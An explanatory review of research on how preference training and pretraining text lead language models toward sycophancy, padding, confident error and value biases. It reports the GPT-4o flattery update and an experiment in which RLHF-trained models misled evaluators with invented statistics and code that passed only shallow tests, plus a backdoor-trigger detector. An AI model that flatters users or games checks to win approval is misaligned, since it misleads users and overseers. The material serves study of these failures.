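The two groups of prompts may explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. Suppose raters prefer agreement 55% of the time on 35% of prompts and 45% of the time on the rest, and the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time on both groups. At strength 5, the overall share of sycophantic answers falls from 30% to about 28%. A developer who looked only at this average would conclude that training had helped slightly, even though the model now endorses the user's mistake more than half the time on the first group.

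These experiments are better evidence about amplification than about human raters. Models instructed to agree with the user or correct them may have written clumsier answers than they would have unprompted. Many public reward models also learn partly from AI labels, so the figure of 30% to 40% doesn't measure how often people favour agreement. The theorem assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, and actual training falls well short of both.

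Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that would stop the increase. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of each answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example with equal rewards, the penalty equals the raters' 0.20-point tilt and would keep the share at 30% at any strength. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect undeserved agreement, and a model under training may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

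### What three collections of human judgments contain

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) provide direct evidence about raters by auditing three sets of preference data. They counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. An AI grader labelled the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then scored each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority verdict of three human labellers 92% of the time.

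The first dataset was HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used. Its crowd workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. The second was Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask questions and vote on two models' answers. The third, Community Alignment, came from a project designed to study differences in values, in which annotators in five countries compared four responses at a time.

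The researchers measured how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap on invalid moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
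| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

People preferred agreement overall, but often most strongly where it was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, the gap in agreement between preferred and rejected responses was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A rater who prefers confirmation of a true statement to a needless challenge has judged well. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred response was 4.1 points less likely than the rejected one to push back wrongly, and only 2.0 points more likely to agree wrongly. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly contradicted.

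The datasets differ most on invalid moral claims, a category that covers users' judgments of other people and of what users may do to them. In one of the grader's reference cases, a landlord has ignored black mould, a child has become ill, and the tenant plans to retaliate by posting bad reviews from several fake accounts. One response sympathises and endorses the plan, while the better one sympathises but suggests a single honest review. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating response to such claims by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less validating one.

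Shapira and colleagues had conjectured a possible reason, which is that bias toward agreement is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they probably share the mistakes in them. Chatbot Arena's voters do rate answers to their own prompts. But the overall gap is larger in HH-RLHF, which fits the conjecture less well, and the three projects also differed in their instructions, their subjects and the models that wrote the answers. Separating these causes would require asking people who wrote the prompts and people who didn't to rate the same answers.

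How much the raters' role matters may also depend on the consequences of a mistake. As the stakes rose, the preference for agreement roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but fell in HH-RLHF from 12.5 to 2.9. One possible explanation is that people judging advice about their own lives want reassurance most when a lot depends on the answer.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) also found a mixed result in 1,404 requests for personal advice, drawn from three preference datasets but mostly from PRISM. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones. But they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, which is arguably the more serious fault.

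### Whether a small tilt is enough

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that raters teach flattery because they generally like agreement. A sceptic can reply that even a small preference matters once it is amplified. This reply is better than it first appears, because the audit's small gaps partly reflect its many ties, and only mixed pairs affect the difference in reward between the two types of answer.

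In Chatbot Arena, for example, the grader flagged only the preferred response for inappropriate agreement in 10.9% of comparisons and only the rejected response in 8.8%, a gap of 2.0 points before rounding. It flagged both or neither in the other 80.3%. When those ties are excluded, raters preferred the flagged response about 55% of the time, the same figure as in the worked example. The figure is about 58% for HH-RLHF and 50% for Community Alignment.

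Two of the three datasets are biased toward agreement enough to matter under strong optimization, and the third has almost no such bias. This supports a limited version of the sceptic's claim, that some ways of collecting human judgments reward undeserved agreement, but not the broader claim that human judgments always do. Community Alignment also suggests that developers can reduce the bias by changing how they collect judgments, although nobody has shown which of its features reduces it.

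Even the 55% and 58% figures need some caution, because a response that agrees too readily may also be clearer or more complete than its rival, and raters may have chosen it for those reasons. A reward model could then learn to reward clarity and completeness but not agreement itself. Sharma and colleagues tried to hold such qualities constant and still found that raters favored responses that matched the user's beliefs. Together, the two studies make a real preference for agreement likely in HH-RLHF, but they don't establish its exact size.

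Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train a model on the three datasets, so their audit shows what raters chose but not what a model would learn from those choices. They point out that a model could learn more sycophancy than the judgments contain. If users in a dataset are mostly right, raters will correctly prefer responses that agree with them, and a reward model may learn the simpler rule that agreement is good. It would then give high scores to responses that agree with users who are wrong. Like the network in the thneeb example, the reward model would have learned a bad rule from good labels, so the flaw would form in training. Labels from an AI judge that made the same correct choices would cause it too.

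Amplification also doesn't depend on who did the judging. The formula gives the same result for a 55% preference whether it comes from a crowd of people or an AI judge, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw agreement grow during training when they gave AI judges rubrics that rewarded it. The mathematics therefore supports the claim that training amplifies human errors, but it can't show that AI judges have the same errors, or smaller ones.

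Other evidence suggests that preference training matters less than many researchers assumed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was already present before that stage. This seriously challenges any account that blames only preference data, but it is weak evidence about human raters, because in two of the three models, AI models wrote the responses in the preference data and human raters did not choose between them. According to Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the preferred response was either the one chosen by GPT-4.1 or another GPT judge, or the one from the larger model.

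### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

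OpenAI later gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

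This is close to what the theory predicts, because the people who press the buttons rate answers to their own questions, as in Chatbot Arena, and the company was optimizing directly for their approval. The case also shows that a preference for agreement can do little harm until a developer changes the weight of another reward, since users presumably liked agreement just as much before the update.

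OpenAI then tested the update on a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and the results were favourable. The update also did well in automated tests, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Casper and colleagues had warned of this kind of failure in 2023.

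The testers, who were also human, noticed something that the aggregate scores didn't show. Specialists who spend hours with a model and know what the company wants from it can make different errors from millions of users pressing a button. Both groups give "human feedback," but evidence against one kind isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

OpenAI's account is informative because the company could see the whole training process, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison of versions with and without the thumbs-up reward, or say whether the main reward came from people, AI judges or both. If AI judgments were part of the main reward, they may have been limiting a human bias, which would support the more hopeful view of AI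 teachers.

### Why people reward bad advice

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States help explain why users might press the thumbs-up button. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when an AI takes their side in a personal conflict. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the original poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with an AI model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

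Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiment with real conflicts and in one of the other two, people who received sycophantic replies were about 13% more willing to return to the same source for advice. They also reported more trust in it, including in its integrity.

After a sycophantic chat about a real dispute, participants also rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who had talked to the critical model, and they were about 10% less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. Half the letters people wrote to the other person after sycophantic replies contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with three-quarters after critical ones. People therefore gave higher ratings to advice that, at least by the forum's standard, had made their judgment worse.

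This is the clearest evidence that people sometimes reward agreement when they shouldn't. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose whether each participant would read a sycophantic reply, so differences between participants can't easily explain the result. The third used a similar comparison. But participants never compared two answers side by side, as raters in RLHF usually do, and a flattering reply may seem less impressive next to a thoughtful criticism. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of the difference could reflect a dislike of criticism. And Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, so the claim that users' approval makes an assistant more sycophantic still depends on the theory and on cases like GPT-4o.

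Telling raters to reward honesty might not stop them from rewarding sycophancy. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the replies only repeated the participants' side of the story. Raters who believe a flattering answer is objective will still choose it when the instructions ask for objectivity.

Ratings may be better when they come from someone other than the user. The uninvolved forum members thought the poster was wrong, while people who put themselves in the poster's place preferred to hear that the poster was right. A developer who pays for ratings can give each conversation to people who aren't involved in it. A developer who relies on thumbs-up data can't, because the person who presses the button is nearly always the one who asked the question.

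## Whether human raters teach length and confident error

Length and tone can sway a rating on any question, whereas flattery can do so only when the user has revealed an opinion or a wish. A hurried rater may mistake a long answer for a thorough one and a confident answer for a correct one. If enough raters do this, training should produce an assistant that pads its answers and sounds sure when it is wrong. The first fault is length bias, a preference for longer responses beyond what their content justifies. The second is the confident falsehood, a false statement made with a confidence that makes people more likely to accept it.

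Length is easier to notice than a confident falsehood, which persuades only people who don't recognise it as false.

### How much of the reward was length

Early users of RLHF noticed that it made answers longer, and mostly attributed this to a quirk of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They trained a small open model, Llama-7B, on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer treated as preferred. RLCD contains no human judgments. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, and the one written after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" is treated as the worse answer.

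The researchers grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token bins, and compared the average reward within each bin. Better content should raise these averages. If training only made answers longer, they would move into higher-scoring bins while the average within each bin stayed the same.

| Dataset | Source of preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
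|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Forum upvotes | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | AI-written pairs | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

On the human judgments, almost all the gain came from length. The share not due to length was 2%, but that figure is a little uncertain because training lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few length bins held answers from both before and after. When the researchers repeated the run with a larger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the share rose to 15%. The Stack figure is high partly because answers there were already close to the maximum length.

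Singhal and colleagues then threw away the reward model and rewarded length directly, using

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

which is highest when an answer reaches a target length L, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. A set of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared the results with the starting model's answers. The assistant rewarded only for length won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The assistant trained in the normal way won 58%, 58% and 63%. Thousands of preferences had therefore bought almost nothing that a word count couldn't supply, at least in the eyes of these judges.

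Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges might simply like long answers. But they also had the judges assess the longest of eight answers from the starting model. On WebGPT and RLCD, these were longer than the length-trained assistant's answers but won only 48% and 52% of the time, so training for length had evidently changed something else too. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from normal text prevented repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. When they removed the penalty, half of the gain over the starting model disappeared on WebGPT and nearly all of it on RLCD.

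### A fair sign that stops being fair

A longer answer is often better because it can include a step or useful example that a shorter one leaves out. In those cases, a rater who picks the longer answer is right, and a reward model that learns "longer is better" has learned something true about the answers it was trained on. But that pattern may no longer hold when the assistant starts producing different kinds of answers.

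Suppose that complete answers to a question are about 200 words long and patchy ones about 100, and that raters choose the complete answer three times out of four. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the complete answer then scores ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher. The reward model could produce this gap by scoring completeness or by adding 1.1 points for every 100 words. Both methods fit the raters' choices equally well, but counting words is much easier to learn. If the assistant then pads a patchy answer to 400 words, a case absent from the data, the word-counting method scores it 2.2 points above the complete answer and predicts that raters would prefer it 90% of the time.

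The reward models in the experiments behaved similarly. The one trained on WebGPT agreed with human choices on 61.5% of pairs it hadn't seen, only about six points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues also tracked its confidence about each training pair. On most pairs it learned almost nothing, and its scores for the two answers stayed close together. The pairs it predicted confidently were mostly those where raters had chosen the longer answer. When it was confident and wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher although the rater chose the shorter one.

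The judgments favored the longer response 56% of the time, and length became most of what the reward model learned. Comparing the labels with the finished model indicates that length bias is partly inherited and partly formed in training. According to the amplification formula, a preference of that size, about the same as the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena, can also grow under optimization. The table gives no evidence that human judgments are more biased toward length than artificial ones. The AI-written pairs had the strongest preference for length, but the three datasets also differ in subject and typical length, so the comparison is weak evidence about human and AI teachers in general.

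The counts also can't show how much of the raters' preference was undeserved, but other evidence suggests that some of it was. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that crowdworkers' quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. They also cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. According to *ODIN* (2024), which proposes a reward that separates length from quality, a wordy and well-formatted but less helpful answer can often deceive AI judges and even human evaluators. If so, replacing human raters with an AI judge wouldn't by itself fix the problem.

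A developer can instead balance the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. The results varied by dataset. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model agreed with raters only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so it had learned little from the human judgments once length no longer predicted the winner. On RLCD, balancing hardly weakened the link between length and reward. Balancing worked well on Stack, where the assistant's answers became shorter than the starting model's, at 148 tokens, and the simulated annotators preferred them to the normally trained assistant's answers 57% of the time.

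### What replaces length

These experiments used small models from 2023, and developers have since built reward models specifically to resist length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 ranking. The test used many school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer averaging about 184 words, a correct answer averaging about 171, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging about 477. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

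The oldest of the five, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length. It picked the correct answer far more often once that answer was padded, so it was responding to length rather than to the mathematics. Several of the newer models were trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, and they sometimes made the opposite error, scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

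Tone was a more consistent problem. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and left others blunt. Of two wrong answers, the hedged one does less harm because it warns the reader, but all five reward models usually scored the blunt one higher. When the correct answer carried the hedge, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training an assistant on such scores rewards it for sounding certain even when it doesn't know the answer.

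Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each fault from inside the reward model. A model represents an answer internally as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over wordy answers and over concise ones, took the difference and scaled it to length one, which gave a direction p that stands for wordiness. They then replaced h with

h − (p · h) p,

which deletes whatever part of h lies along that direction. This reduced the errors caused by length, and the same method with a direction for hedging reduced the penalty on uncertainty. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 70.1% to between 69.3% and 70.1%.

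The method failed for sycophancy. Even on questions that the reward models could answer correctly on their own, they favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Deleting the direction for agreement also damaged agreement with users who were right, because the two kinds of agreement were entangled. Some flaws therefore resist correction even when models may have learned them from people, so failing to fix a flaw learned from AI feedback would prove less about that feedback than it seems to.

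Human raters might not share one of the other faults they found, which is that the scores depended slightly on how typical an answer was of particular language models' writing. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in size, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. But the answers in human preference data come from language models too, so human choices could also teach a reward model to favour a familiar style. None of these tests measured people, so they can't show that raters are the source of any of these faults.

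Correcting one fault can also create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of the newer reward models, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels, including zero. The average answer was 204 tokens with no penalty and 170 with the largest. Between those two settings, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have missed the decline.

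Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score answers without them as confident. Without the penalty, stated confidence and trivia accuracy both stayed where they started, so RLHF alone didn't cause them to change. Shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that helped the model answer correctly, in which case some of the lost accuracy has nothing to do with tone.

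A simplified case in their proofs shows when a swap like this happens. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's length, its confidence and its true quality, and the starting model's answers follow a bell curve. Removing length from the reward then changes the trained model's averages as follows:

change in confidence = −Cov(length, confidence) / τ,

change in quality = −Cov(length, quality) / τ.

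The covariances describe how these features vary together in the starting model's answers, and τ again sets the penalty for moving away from that model. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident, the first covariance is negative and the correction makes the trained model more confident. If its longer answers tend to be better, the correction lowers quality.

A benchmark that scores a fixed set of answers measures neither covariance for the model that a developer is about to train. Lamparth and colleagues proved that its results can therefore be identical whether a correction succeeds, swaps one fault for another or makes the model worse, even if the benchmark includes every answer's true quality. In an example they give, a published correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a pooled set of prompts. But training compares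 answers to the same prompt. Measured that way, all four newer reward models ended up penalizing length, three of them with a stronger link to length than before the correction. Among 30 published works on such corrections, Lamparth and colleagues found none that reported enough to show that the correction had removed a fault rather than moved it.

The same mechanism might cause a length penalty to increase sycophancy, but the evidence for this is weaker. Eight models gave a total of 14,375 answers to forum posts in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault. The answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour agreement. In the training experiment, though, the penalty produced no statistically significant change in sycophancy.

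This makes it harder to blame raters for overconfident assistants, because part of the overconfidence may come from a developer's attempt to fix another problem. That part would appear just as readily if an AI had made the original judgments.

### When an assured tone hides mistakes

Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of answers while keeping the task the same by giving five language models an instruction before each request. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if unfamiliar with the topic. Another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. The requests were for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see the instructions, then marked each answer for several kinds of error.

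The instructions might also change how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group marked a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

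Of the answers in three tones, the assertive ones had the most errors according to the researchers but the fewest according to the crowdworkers. In the cautious answers, the crowdworkers marked nearly six errors for every ten that the researchers marked, but in the assertive answers they marked only one for every ten. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

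The researchers checked only 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, so each of their percentages is probably based on between 6 and 15 errors. They also describe their own judgments as "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". The crowdworkers' figures come from many more answers, and they show the same pattern when the researchers sort by how assertive the answers sounded instead of by the instruction.

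The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken less than three minutes. Checking every claim in two answers usually takes longer.

A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, which is closer to what a reward model learns from. In the first part of the study, refusals lowered this score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues offer only what they call preliminary evidence about the effect of training. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality, but the two models differ in many other ways.

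### Answers that survive a quick check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the missing experiment, which trained models on approval and then measured whether people had become easier to fool. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

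The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. They based one version's reward on evaluations that people had made, without a time limit, of earlier arguments on the same kind of question, and the other's on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests supplied with each problem, out of an average of 34. Passing these tests had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts.

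| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier evaluations | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

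Carelessness doesn't explain this. Wen and colleagues trained the evaluators, dropped those who performed badly during practice and paid more for correct verdicts. On the reading task, evaluators used their full three minutes on answers from before and after RLHF. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators on the two versions of the reading task, and for 90% on programming. The errors went in the same direction across evaluators, which makes them systematic.

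After RLHF, the models' errors were harder to detect. The reading model had invented evidence before RLHF, some of it nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards, it argued consistently for one answer and supported it with plausible but invented statistics. One evaluator wrote that these statistics showed the answer was correct. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate parts, which made faults harder to find by reading. Evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

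The researchers also trained models on the true answers and the complete sets of tests, to check whether reinforcement learning always has this effect. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer extra mistakes than after training on the imperfect rewards. The misleading behaviour therefore came mainly from rewarding something other than correctness.

These results are strong evidence that training models for approval can make people worse at judging their answers, but they are less conclusive about how often this happens in practice. The models had only about seven billion parameters, and evaluators gave a single verdict on each answer under tight time limits. Evaluators with more time or expertise might have done better. The programming experiment didn't train on human judgments, so it shows what happens when a reward depends on the kinds of checks people tend to make, whatever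 the source of the reward.

There is also some doubt about whether the reading model was given the passage. Wen and colleagues' summary of the training data lists the question and the answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. Without it, the model could hardly have learned to answer much more accurately, and could have improved little except its persuasiveness. But the researchers describe arguments that quoted real fragments of the passage, and the model did become more accurate when they rewarded correct answers. Even if the doubt is justified, it affects the finding of unchanged accuracy more than the finding that people accepted more wrong answers.

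### Errors people prefer and errors they miss

Raters can reward a bad answer because they like something about it or because they don't realise it is bad. One way to tell which is to point out the fault and ask again. Raters who still choose the answer prefer it despite the fault, while those who switch had missed the fault. None of these experiments did this, but their designs give a fairly good idea of what the result would be.

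Raters mostly reward length out of preference, since anyone would notice 200 extra words. The crowdworkers and evaluators who let false statements through had mostly missed the errors. Their job was to find errors, and the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues lost money whenever they failed. Raters probably reward an assured tone for both reasons, since they may enjoy reading it and it also makes them less likely to check.

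Wen and colleagues similarly distinguish faults that developers can spot from faults that mislead them. A developer who reads a few padded answers will notice the padding and can then balance the data or change the reward. But a few persuasive falsehoods may only reassure the developer that training has gone well.

An AI judge told to ignore length could help with preferences, but this advantage isn't unique to AI. Balancing the pairs was meant to do the same on Stack, where the preferences came from people. Such a judge also wouldn't guarantee a better assistant. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, answers became shorter as intended, but accuracy on trivia fell by 15 points.

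AI judges can help more with the errors that people miss. A judge can read a 5,000-token passage in seconds and write thirty tests for a program instead of two or three. A principle such as "prefer the true answer" adds little, because the human evaluators already wanted the true answer but lacked time and, on the hardest problems, skill. The gain therefore depends on whether the judge can detect the error. If it accepts the same falsehood as the raters, it will reward it too.

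The programming reward was an automatic check that wasn't limited by fatigue or time, yet it still trained a model that misled people, because two simple tests left too much unchecked. An AI judge that checks more will leave fewer gaps, but training will still push the assistant toward those that remain. These may differ from the gaps people leave, so a person reviewing the assistant might catch some errors that the judge missed. That is much less likely when the reward and the reviewer check answers in the same way.

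Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations for signs of bad behaviour. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on programs written by a model trained with ordinary RLHF.

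## Biases that models take from human text

Before a model gets any feedback from raters, it learns from trillions of words, most of them from people, and it can pick up human flaws in the process.

During pretraining, the developer penalizes the model by −ln q for each word, where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the training text often asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and 70% of the answers wrongly say yes. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average penalty of about 0.61, while a model that gives the true answer a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 1.64. Training would push the second model away from the truth, because its task is to predict what people write. Prejudices and verbal habits get into the model in the same way.

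### Flowers, insects and names

Researchers first measured these biases in systems far simpler than today's. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) studied GloVe, a program that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it. GloVe produced these lists from 840 billion tokens of web text, without any human ratings. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity.

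The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words. People are much quicker to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the reverse. GloVe has no reaction times, so the researchers used cosines instead:

score of a word = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words.

If "rose" averaged 0.30 with "love", "peace" and the other pleasant words, and 0.10 with "filth", "poison" and the other unpleasant ones, its score would be 0.20. After scoring 25 flowers and 25 insects, the researchers calculated

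effect size = (average flower score − average insect score) / standard deviation of all 50 scores.

The effect size was 1.50 out of a maximum of 2, which would require all flowers to share one score and all insects to share another. The original test on people had an effect size of 1.35, but the two figures aren't comparable because the earlier one describes variation among people and the new one describes variation among words.

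The same calculation showed that names common among white Americans were closer to the pleasant words than names common among Black Americans, with an effect size of 1.41. Women's names were closer to words about family, and men's to words about careers (1.81). The method also recovered facts. Across 50 occupations, the strength of GloVe's association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in each occupation. A program that learns from word patterns doesn't store prejudice separately from facts, so deleting everything it has learned about gender would also delete some accurate information. The draft concluded that developers could compensate for such prejudice but not eliminate it. The final version, published in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, dropped "necessarily" from the title.

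### Popular mistakes

Training text can also teach models false beliefs. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception or superstition. They called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the training text made it likely. If models were making this kind of mistake, larger ones should do worse, because they predict text better.

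Larger models were generally less truthful. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless. The largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In another family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a single human participant who could use the internet.

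Another possible explanation is that the questions confused GPT-3 through odd wording. Lin and colleagues had tested many of them on the model and discarded those it consistently got right, which could have selected for oddly worded ones. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the questions wasn't the problem. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores.

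These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Some slightly newer models in Lin and colleagues' appendix already did better, though still much worse than the human participant. An assistant released in 2026 is unlikely to claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Even a perfect score would be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public for five years and may be in the training data. The experiment still shows that better prediction doesn't by itself make a model more truthful.

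### Love and freedom

Word lists can also reveal leanings in much newer systems. Developers normally build a reward model by training an existing language model to produce scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma models and six on Meta's Llama models. They used 54 prompts, half of them versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half about the worst thing. They took the possible answers from word lists that psychologists use to study two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

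When ranking words as the greatest thing, the Llama-based reward models placed agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones placed communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the scores reflected more than how familiar each word was. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based reward model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based one.

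The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even in versions that had only been pretrained. But different preference data could still have contributed to the gap between the finished reward models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same.

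The researchers varied the training data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. Another developer's pair of Llama and Gemma reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that developer used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

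This is good evidence that reward models inherit leanings from pretraining, but it doesn't show that the leanings are flaws, since nobody can say that "freedom" is a more correct answer than "love". The researchers also scored mostly one-word answers. Pretraining data isn't quite the same as human text, because companies choose and filter the text differently and may add material written by other models.

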